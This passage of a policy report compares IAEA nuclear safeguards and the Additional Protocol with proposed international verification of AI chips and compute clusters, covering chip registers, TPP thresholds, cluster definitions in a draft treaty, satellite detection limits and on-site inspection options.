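The Additional Protocol supplies more of those tools, first by widening what a state must declare. Besides the information on mines, yellowcake and exempt material, the state must describe every building on a nuclear site, report exports of specified nuclear equipment and outline its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. It must also declare certain manufacturing, such as making centrifuge parts, and government-backed fuel-cycle research that does not involve nuclear material.

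Inspectors can follow up through complementary access, which covers places that routine inspections do not. They can ask to enter any place on a declared nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also visit mines and concentration plants, and ask to see declared research and manufacturing locations to resolve a question or inconsistency. The protocol forbids them to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so complementary access is not a second system of routine accounting.

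The protocol gives the IAEA a narrower right at locations the state has not declared. Inspectors can ask to collect environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces to pick up microscopic particles. If the samples don't resolve the question, inspectors can look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, such as by allowing sampling nearby. Sampling across a wide area needs separate approval from the Board.

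In Iran, sampling by inspectors revealed processed uranium particles at three undeclared locations, according to the Congressional Research Service. The IAEA used both the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol to request information and access. The particles gave the agency evidence of possible undeclared material that it could ask Iran to explain, though they didn't prove that Iran was making a weapon.

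The protocol also protects secrets. At a state's request, inspectors and officials arrange managed access, which might involve covering equipment or keeping inspectors away from a sensitive process. These arrangements must still allow the checks needed for credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Even under the protocol, states do not have to account fully for some important items. The 2015 nuclear deal let inspectors monitor Iran's manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran ended this monitoring in February 2021 but agreed to keep applying its ordinary safeguards agreement. By June 2026, the IAEA had reported that it had permanently lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and yellowcake. The ordinary agreement had not required full accounts of any of them, although a state needs centrifuges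 or similar equipment to turn natural uranium into bomb material.

### Inspections at declared sites only

A proposed nuclear cooperation deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia illustrates how states can adopt only part of the Additional Protocol. The two governments signed the deal in July 2026 without requiring Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). Saudi Arabia recently accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and a separate US-Saudi text on inspections went to the IAEA's Board for approval.

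Reuters saw that text and described it in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, published on 18 November. Inspectors could visit any place on a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. These notice periods match the Additional Protocol's, but the text leaves out the protocol's short-notice access to undeclared sites.

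The text says that uranium enrichment and the separation of plutonium from used fuel will take place only on covered sites. A secret enrichment plant elsewhere would break this promise, but the short-notice visits would not cover it. Inspectors would have to rely on other evidence, such as satellite images, and then perhaps seek a special inspection under the safeguards agreement, a process that involves consultations and possible delays.

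Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the arrangements "very satisfactory" but acknowledged that the Additional Protocol provides more access. His judgement is reasonable if the aim is to watch declared plants closely, but harder to accept if inspectors are also meant to find undeclared ones, as they failed to do in Iraq. Critics of the wider deal also object that it does not bar Saudi Arabia from enrichment. The crown prince has said that the country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. The US Congress had yet to approve the deal when Reuters reported on the text.

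### Weapons work without nuclear material

A state can do a good deal of weapons research before it has any plutonium or high enriched uranium. Engineers can test conventional explosives, build detonators and run computer models of a nuclear explosion. The law is less clear on whether the IAEA may investigate such work than on whether it may look for undeclared uranium.

The narrower view ties inspectors' authority to the safeguarded object, nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2005 that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". Its job was to make sure states had declared all their nuclear material. In a 2006 report, he wrote that the agency's authority to pursue possible weapons work was limited without "some nexus to nuclear material".

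On the broader view, inspectors need not show that a building contains nuclear material before they ask to enter it. The Congressional Research Service agrees, but notes that member states dispute the IAEA's rights of access to places that may not contain nuclear material. It expects the Board to be more willing to support a special inspection when the location is more closely connected to nuclear material.

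Under paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153, the "exclusive purpose" of safeguards is to verify that nuclear material has not been diverted, which favours ElBaradei's narrower reading. But paragraph 73 permits special inspections when the agency lacks adequate information, and it doesn't limit them to buildings that contain uranium. The agreement is probably best read as allowing inspectors to investigate weapons research when doing so could help them find undeclared material or establish its purpose. A general search for bomb designs would be much harder to justify.

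The Additional Protocol only partly closes this gap. It requires states to declare fuel-cycle research, such as work on enrichment and reactors, even when the research involves no nuclear material. The requirement excludes basic science and does not cover the design of a bomb's explosive components. Environmental sampling would not help much either, because computer modelling leaves no uranium particles to detect.

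In these cases the IAEA can depend heavily on a state's cooperation, as it did in Iran. In 2005 its Board urged Iran to allow access to people, documents about purchases, research locations and certain military workshops. Iran had no international legal obligation to do so at the time. It also worried that answering questions about possible weapons work would expose secrets about its conventional forces and missiles.

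Iran later provided some information about alleged research on explosives and neutron calculations. In 2015, alongside the nuclear deal, it completed agreed steps to address the outstanding questions. The IAEA then concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. The agency reached this finding only after years of negotiation, during which Iran often withheld what inspectors wanted.

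### Four questions for an AI mandate

The same test can be put to chips, compute clusters, training runs and model weights. For each candidate object, a drafter would need to answer four questions:

1. **What must be declared?** The definition decides what a state or company can lawfully leave out, and whether equipment or research related to the object has to appear in a declaration.
2. **What records are kept?** Inspectors need records that they can compare with something the operator doesn't control.
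3. **Where may inspectors go?** Access might stop at declared data centres, or it might extend to undeclared ones and to computers that hold a copy of a model.
4. **What finding can they reach?** Confirming that no declared chip is missing is different from confirming that no secret cluster exists.

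## What could inspectors examine under a mandate on chips?

Of the four candidate objects, AI chips resemble nuclear material most closely. Under a mandate on chips, inspectors could establish how many declared chips a state has, where they are, who owns them and whether anyone has tampered with them. They would learn very little about what the chips compute.

### Are chips the fissile material of AI?

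The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, sets out the case for verifying computing power, or compute. Developers can't train frontier models without it, and large installations are easy to detect. Governments can restrict access to hardware in a way they can't with data or algorithms, and engineers can measure how fast it runs. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, also makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

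*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes similar bottlenecks elsewhere in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, because so few factories are involved, governments could track every new AI chip, or halt production if tracking failed.

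Critics of the nuclear comparison think chips are harder to control than this suggests. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) accept that computing power is the closest thing AI has to plutonium or enriched uranium, but argue that suppliers cannot reliably keep it from others. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and expect Chinese companies to catch up with today's leading manufacturers eventually.

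This objection is strong against an export cartel, in which a few suppliers deny a product to everyone else, but weaker against an inspection agreement. Comprehensive safeguards apply to uranium whether a state imported it or mined it, and a chip agreement that included China could likewise cover both imported and Chinese-made chips. A state outside the agreement could still build its own chip industry, but probably not soon or in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so for some years. Horowitz and Kahn make a stronger point when they note that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. An agreement would therefore have to lower its thresholds over time.

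Chips also have a very wide range of civilian uses. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) agree that governments can control access to chips, but argue that AI has no equivalent of the line between civilian and military nuclear programmes. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, but an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

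Civilian use did not prevent nuclear safeguards, which exist largely to monitor civilian material. Baker lists nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the difficulties that AI verification would probably share with nuclear arms control. Nuclear inspectors do not have to approve each use of uranium, because they can check whether any is missing. A state that wants to turn declared civilian uranium into a bomb generally has to move it or process it further, and safeguards are designed to reveal that. This approach is less useful for chips, because a data centre operator can switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work without moving it, and the inventory would still balance.

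Horowitz and Kahn's other main objection is that a nuclear weapon has a binary value because even a crude one transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Chips therefore have no natural counterpart to the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA associates with one weapon. Drafters could still choose a number, as lawmakers do for speed limits and pollution. But inspectors would find it harder to say what the loss of 500 chips meant than the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium.

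Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, stress that nuclear materials give off distinctive signatures, so inspectors can detect tiny traces of secret work. They describe AI as essentially software, but that fits model weights much better than chips, which inspectors can see and count. Declared chips would be easier to count than uranium, but hidden chips would be harder to trace because they leave behind nothing like uranium particles. Inspectors could not swab a wall to find out whether an empty room had once held chips.

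A chip is in some ways more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Both are reusable, specialised machines, and no part of either ends up in the product. A chip mandate would make production equipment the safeguarded object, whereas comprehensive nuclear safeguards do not require a full account even of centrifuges. Inspectors would measure a state's capacity to develop AI, but would need other evidence to know what it had developed.

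### What counts as an AI chip?

An agreement could define AI chips by their performance, intended purpose or manufacturing process. The choice matters most for consumer GPUs, the graphics cards in gaming computers, which can also do AI calculations.

US export rules use a performance measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also adopt in their draft treaty:

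*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each one consists of a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula doubles the figure. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. An Nvidia H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers:

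*2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840*

The first part of the calculation, 2 × 495, gives the 990 trillion operations per second that define one H100-equivalent. Multiplying by bit length allows fair comparisons between chips that work at different precisions. For example, a chip that handled 8-bit numbers at twice the H100's 16-bit speed would get the same score. The formula excludes "sparse" speeds, which manufacturers reach by letting the chip skip zeros.

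TPP is useful because an inspector can calculate it from a chip's specifications and check it with a test. It leaves out other features that matter for training, such as memory, though Scher and colleagues consider these less important than speed. The larger problem is that a fixed threshold for individual chips gives manufacturers a reason to design just below it. If an agreement covered chips with a TPP of 10,000 or more, a chip with a TPP of 9,900 would be exempt, yet 16 of them would match the total TPP of ten H100s. A rule based only on performance would also cover any consumer GPU that was fast enough and exclude slower ones, regardless of how their owners used them.

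A definition based on a chip's purpose could exclude gaming cards, however fast they are. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", including GPUs and TPUs, and say that an annex would have to make this definition more precise. Their definition may also include hardware designed for other purposes that works well for AI. That addition closes a loophole, but it could bring many consumer GPUs back under the definition.

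Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary processors from their analysis and leave open whether someone could use them to break an agreement. They warn that new training methods need less communication between chips, which makes scattered consumer hardware more useful. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres could cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less, but only if people cannot use commodity chips to get around the rules.

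Purpose is also hard to prove, because the manufacturer supplies most of the evidence. US regulators have dealt with this by requiring companies that fabricate or package certain advanced chips to presume that the chips are restricted and "designed or marketed for data centers" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The companies can overcome this presumption only in specified ways. An international agreement could likewise make the manufacturer show that a chip falls outside the definition.

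The broadest definition is based on the manufacturing process. Scher and colleagues define "advanced computer chips" as those made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, a label for a generation of manufacturing technology. This would include consumer GPUs and the processors in modern phones and laptops, but not chips made with older processes, even if someone found a way to use them for AI. The definition could help inspectors decide which factories to watch, but no inspectorate could keep accounts of every phone. In the draft treaty, AI chips are a subset of this category.

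Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they set the main threshold by combined computing capacity. Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents has to be monitored if its owner could configure it to train or run AI models. This makes the exact definition of an AI chip less important, but it also changes the safeguarded object from a chip to a compute cluster.

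A total processing performance (TPP) figure would be clearer at signature than the nuclear purpose test in paragraph 34(c) of INFCIRC/153, but it would go out of date faster, because the IAEA could reinterpret the purpose test as industry changed. The most practical definition would probably combine a performance figure with a purpose test and let a technical body revise the figure.

### Where would the accounts begin?

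A fabrication plant makes many processors at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. After the wafer has been cut up, a packaging plant joins each working processor to its memory. The finished chip is tested, sold and installed in a server. An agreement could begin full accounts at any of these stages:

| Starting point | What inspectors would count | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Wafers leaving the fabrication plant | Very little, but nobody yet knows how many usable chips each wafer will yield |
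| Packaged chip | Finished chips that have passed testing | Processors diverted before packaging |
| Sale | Chips listed in contracts and shipping papers | Chips that a company makes for its own use, and unreported resales |
| Installation | Chips in declared data centres | Chips kept in storage or smuggled on the way |

The packaged chip is the closest match for the starting point of nuclear safeguards. Packaging is the first stage at which an inspector can test the performance of a complete product and record it under its own serial number. A wafer is more like uranium ore, whose useful content is hard to measure. Manufacturers could report wafers and high-bandwidth memory in less detail, much as states report yellowcake, and full accounts could begin at the packaging plant.

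A mandate that started at the sale of chips would be easier to fit into existing trade law, but it would miss unreported transactions, as the trade reports for yellowcake do. It could also miss chips that a company designed for its own data centres, because the company might never sell them.

The main proposals start with chip production. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor factories and track each new AI chip until it reaches a declared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Governments have already placed some duties on companies before chips are sold. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, set out checks for chip fabricators and for companies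 that package and test chips. These measures require companies to check their customers, but they give no international body the right to count the chips produced.

### Counting by serial number

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between bulk material, such as powder, and items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Chips are items, so an inspector can list each one in a register and follow it from place to place, without the measurement errors that complicate accounting at a plutonium plant.

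Suppose an imaginary data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, ships out 500 and has 100 destroyed:

*10,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 100 = 11,400 chips expected*

If the register lists 11,400 chips and inspectors find 11,388, the register shows which 12 are missing. The operator cannot attribute the gap to material stuck in the pipes, as the operator of a uranium plant could.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains most of what such a system would need, although it applies only to chips in groups above the 16 H100-equivalent threshold. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of the chips' type, quantity, location and serial numbers, and of how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days. A technical body would receive 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and have to approve it, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

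Broken chips would still count as working chips in the accounts until the technical body certified their destruction. Nobody could salvage or resell their components without permission. Without these rules, an operator could report a working chip as broken and move it to a secret site.

Serial numbers can be copied, so an operator might remove a chip and leave a dummy with the same label in its place. Inspectors would therefore need to test some of the chips. They could test a random sample instead of every chip, but this would detect large diversions more reliably than small ones. If 100 of 10,000 chips were dummies, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten were dummies, the chance would fall to about 26%.

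*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a broader document, a hardware inventory report in which a developer or data centre operator would list its chips along with processors, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. The operator would submit it confidentially, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA. The paper looks for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools, and this report is its counterpart to the physical inventory listing, an itemised report of the nuclear material at a facility, including its type, quantity, form and location.

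Krawec rates the feasibility of a hardware inventory report as low, though she considers the idea conceptually sound. Such a report needs a central body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists. She rates a public database of open-source information about AI as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Her low rating is a fair judgement of what could happen in the near future, but it is a weak reason to leave the report out of a treaty that would create the missing body.

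Examining the additional equipment on Krawec's list would be useful even if chips alone were the safeguarded object. For example, inspectors would have reason to ask why a hall had cooling and network connections for 20,000 chips but only 10,000 in its register.

### The chips that already exist

Tracking new production would not show where existing chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, an AI research group, that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, about 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, both smaller known companies and unknown ones.

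Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips, though it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Governments could do better by requiring companies to report and searching sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the untraced stock could be linked to owners, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each, if one actor somehow held them all.

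An incomplete opening inventory is dangerous because later accounts do not correct it. If a state left 50,000 chips out of its first declaration, the register could still balance every year. Iraq's secret programme escaped nuclear inspectors in the same way.

The problem should become less serious as old chips wear out and newer, tracked ones overtake them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement succeeds in tracking all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. They are right about supply, but an old hidden stock could stay dangerous for longer if developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. Finding that stock would require searching for undeclared sites, which involves locating clusters more than counting chips.

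### What inspectors could establish

Under a chip mandate, a state would declare every chip that met the definition, with its type, serial number, owner and location. Factories would declare what they produced. The state could lawfully leave out chips below the threshold, and also training data, software and model weights, unless the agreement added them as supporting information.

The most useful records would be those the chips' owner doesn't control. Inspectors could compare a data centre's register with the packaging plant's output and with shipping documents. They could also compare the plant's declared output with what its suppliers delivered. Each model of AI chip uses a set amount of high-bandwidth memory, so a plant that received enough memory for 100,000 chips and declared 80,000 would have to account for the difference.

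Inspectors could visit packaging plants, warehouses, data centres, repair shops and places where companies destroy old hardware. If drafters copied the limits in INFCIRC/153, routine visits would cover only agreed points at those sites. Inspectors would have no reason to visit an AI company's research office if it rented all its computing power and kept no covered chips on site. Nuclear inspectors are in much the same position with a laboratory that designs bombs but holds no uranium.

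After a successful inspection, inspectors could conclude that the declared chips existed, were where the state said they were and belonged to the declared owners. They could also look for broken seals or altered hardware. They could not conclude that the state had no other chips, or that the declared chips had been used only for permitted work.

Better instruments would narrow this last gap only slightly at first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-protected power meters and network monitors that operators could add to existing hardware. These would measure how much energy chips used and record how they communicated over time, but not what they computed. Future chips might have mechanisms that confirm what they have computed without exposing private data. Expert estimates for such mechanisms range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

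Even if the technology worked, inspectors would need legal permission to use it. A right to check that a chip is present and intact does not by itself include a right to read a record of what the chip computed. Drafters would have to grant that access explicitly, and the agreement would then cover the use of chips as well as their existence.

### A chip rule stretched to cover use

The United States has recently extended its own chip controls in this direction. The Scientific Advisory Board had noted that developers can get around controls on where hardware is located by renting computing power in another country. US law allowed this for years. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to its export regulations,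 and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import without a licence.

A new rule narrowed that freedom on 19 November 2026. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency described its aim as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

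The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still attaches to hardware. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they are destined for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China. Suppliers and data centres have to investigate who their customers are and who owns them.

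Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840). It applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and operate as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between connected buildings.

One provision covers changes after export. If an overseas data centre has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips have a combined TPP of about 11.1 million. If it later rents out 800, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the data centre needs a licence, although no chip has moved or changed owner. An inspector could not detect this change from a complete register of serial numbers.

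The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. If the Chinese customer used all 800 chips for that purpose, the licence requirement would not apply. Whether the rental is lawful therefore depends on who the customer is, how much computing power it receives and what it uses the chips for.

An official checking compliance would need rental contracts, company ownership records and some evidence of what the chips had been running. The rule is a national licensing measure and gives international inspectors no access to any of these. A treaty with similar conditions would have to explicitly give inspectors access to such records, because they could not justify asking for most of them just to count chips.

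## What could inspectors examine under a mandate on compute clusters?

The US rule on remote access applies only above a threshold of combined computing capacity, so renting out a few chips does not trigger it. A mandate on compute clusters would go further and make combined capacity the safeguarded object. Inspectors would account for places where someone could carry out a large training run, and could mostly ignore groups of chips too small for one.

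### A place with a capacity

A cluster is more like a nuclear facility than like nuclear material. Like an enrichment plant, it stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and matters because of how much it can produce in a given time. INFCIRC/153 defines a facility as any of several types of plant, such as a reactor or an enrichment plant, or any location that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. An AI agreement could similarly cover any site with more than a certain number of H100-equivalents.

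Under a cluster mandate, the safeguarded object would be the facility itself rather than something inside it, which makes the accounts of what is covered less stable. Suppose an agreement covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and a company has 12 in each of two towns. The company has nothing to declare until it joins the two sites with a fast fibre link, which creates a covered cluster of 24 without moving any chips. Inspectors would therefore have to check how chips were connected as well as count them.

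Declarations could begin before a site has any chips. INFCIRC/153 requires a state to supply design information about a new facility before nuclear material arrives. Data centres take months or years to build. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group tracks construction in satellite images, from land clearing to finished roofs. A state could declare a large data centre when it approves construction, and full procedures could start once the site holds enough chips to pass the limit.

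### The covered chip cluster

The fullest definition so far is the "covered chip cluster" in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Their draft would ban large training runs in order to prevent the development of superintelligence. A covered chip cluster has a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and its chips meet at least one of these conditions:

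- They are in the same physical location.
- The links between separate servers have a total bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- They form a network to work on the same task.

Few people would exceed these thresholds by accident, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Because the servers are in one location and total 24 H100-equivalents, they form a covered cluster even if no cable joins them. If the owner had kept two of the servers in one city and the third in another, the first site would have exactly 16 H100-equivalents and the second eight, so neither would be above the limit. All 24 chips would again count as one cluster if a link faster than 25 Gbit/s joined the sites, or if the servers worked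 on the same task over a slower link.

Article V of the draft forbids states from breaking up a cluster so that it no longer meets the definition, or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Moving the third server could therefore be a violation, even though a company that had always kept identical equipment in two cities would comply. An inspector who found the two sites would need to know where the chips had been before, and perhaps why the owner had moved them.

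The wording needs tightening in three places. The definition begins with "any set of AI chips", which could include chips scattered across a country and make the conditions about location and networking pointless. Article V suggests a narrower meaning, because it lets small groups of chips stay outside declared facilities. The draft also doesn't specify how close chips must be to share a location. For its public database, Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre, usually if they are less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them. A rule that treated each building separately would let an owner spread chips around a campus to avoid coverage. Article II covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and Article V exempts those below 16, so the status of a cluster of exactly 16, or two standard H100 servers, is unclear.

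### How the cluster limit fits the training limits

Developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP under the draft, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A limit on unmonitored clusters supports these rules only if a cluster just below it would take impractically long to reach them. The time depends on the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, the share of that speed that a real training run achieves:

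*time = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)*

At 50% utilisation, 16 H100-equivalents perform 7.92 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (16 × 990 trillion × 0.5):

*10²² ÷ (7.92 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days*

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about four years. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach that total in about 23 days.

Scher and colleagues estimate times half as long because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their draft counts each 8-bit operation in full. An operator training this way could therefore cross the ban's threshold in about two years with 16 chips.

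The cluster limit fits the ban fairly well. Few developers would wait two to four years for a single run, and a run that long would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to expose it. The limit fits the approval rule poorly, because a site too small to declare could finish a run that needed approval in about two weeks, with no inspector present. Lowering the limit would hardly help, since even one H100 would pass 10²² FLOP in about eight months. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because they think training at such a small scale probably poses minimal risk.

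A separate rule bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train models that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100-equivalents would reach that figure in about five months at 16-bit precision. This mismatch is more serious because the training is illegal and five months is a practical length for a project.

### How small can a hidden site be?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts (MW) of power, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, confidence drops sharply.

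Cooling equipment explains most of the difference. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. Epoch AI's analysts also look for backup generators and electrical substations. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW one may have no distinctive external features.

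The 10 MW figure comes from a test of software that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. The software identified every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed the only four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open-research analysis. It shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but it doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues reach a similar judgement without a separate test. They think agencies can probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

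The figure may also be too optimistic. Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than knowing where to look for one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as warning that some sites will be too obscure for its initial search, and that many sites under 100 MW could together provide significant computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a state conceals its data centres, nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. As chips become more efficient, a 10 MW site will also be able to hold more H100-equivalents than it can now.

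The training times and detection estimates can be set side by side:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Visibility without deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 6 hours | Hard to miss |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 days | Satellites mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | Resembles many commercial buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 months | Nothing distinctive outside |
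| 16 | 0.02 MW | 4 years | Nothing distinctive outside |

Sites with roughly 100 to 10,000 H100-equivalents are the most worrying, because they are powerful enough to break the ban within months or days but satellites may not reveal them. Inspectors would need other evidence to find them, such as sales records or a tip from an employee.

### Declarations and records

Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to locate its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a monitored facility, but would still own them and could use them remotely. This would give inspectors fewer places to visit. States could lawfully leave out every separate site below the limit, however many there were.

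The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters. In Scher and colleagues' own timetable, authorities find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They have two years to find the rest. A staged legal deadline would match that timetable better and would not put states in breach over clusters they had not yet been able to find.

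A cluster declaration would need to include the equivalent of nuclear design information, such as details of the building's power supply and cooling, as well as the register of chips and their connections that the draft requires. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with the electricity supplier's meter readings, which the data centre doesn't control. If a site declared 2,000 H100-equivalents but used 5 MW, more than twice what those chips would normally need, the operator would have to explain the excess.

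Electricity records are less useful for finding unknown sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Factories and cryptocurrency mines can also use large amounts of power day and night, so a steady 10 MW load justifies a closer look but doesn't show that a building contains AI chips.

### Continuous access or random checks?

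Article VII of the draft gives inspectors continuous on-site access to verify all chip use at declared clusters. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and check operators' statements about what the chips were computing. If these methods could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The technical body that runs inspections could also limit the speed of the chips or of the connections between them.

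Keeping an inspector at a site around the clock is much more intrusive than ordinary nuclear safeguards. It takes 1,095 inspector-days a year (three eight-hour shifts × 365 days), whereas INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections at a reactor to 50 inspector-days a year. Scher and colleagues point to a domestic precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, and a company might object more strongly to a permanent team that included nationals of a rival state.

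*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a lighter system. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or server racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. To protect trade secrets, they would not need to examine the customer's data or software. Fear of losing trade secrets has blocked inspections before. In the 1990s, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason.

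Random checks could work well against a large diversion. In a data centre with 320 racks of 32 chips each, an operator might disable the monitoring on 32 racks to carry out a secret training run. Those racks would hold 1,024 chips, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. An inspector who checked 20 racks at random would have about an 89% chance of choosing at least one of the altered ones. The inspector would still have to recognise the tampering, and might find nothing if the operator had restored the equipment before the visit.

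The greater difficulty is that Belfield's inspectors would depend on working remote monitoring. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most of the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty are speculative or still need research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how power meters and network monitors on existing clusters might fill part of the gap sooner. Separate trusted computers would analyse the readings, along with data intercepted between chips, without revealing confidential data to inspectors. This approach also has unsolved technical problems.

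Continuous access is therefore the safer choice for an agreement that has to work soon, and random checks would make more sense once inspectors could trust the monitoring equipment. Scher and colleagues expect a similar progression, with remote monitoring replacing some on-site access as the technology matures. An agreement could include a provision that reduces access once the equipment passes agreed tests.

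### Access to undeclared sites

A state that suspected a secret cluster could ask for a challenge inspection under Article X of the draft. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. This would make it hard to remove a large cluster unnoticed, though an operator could still delete files.

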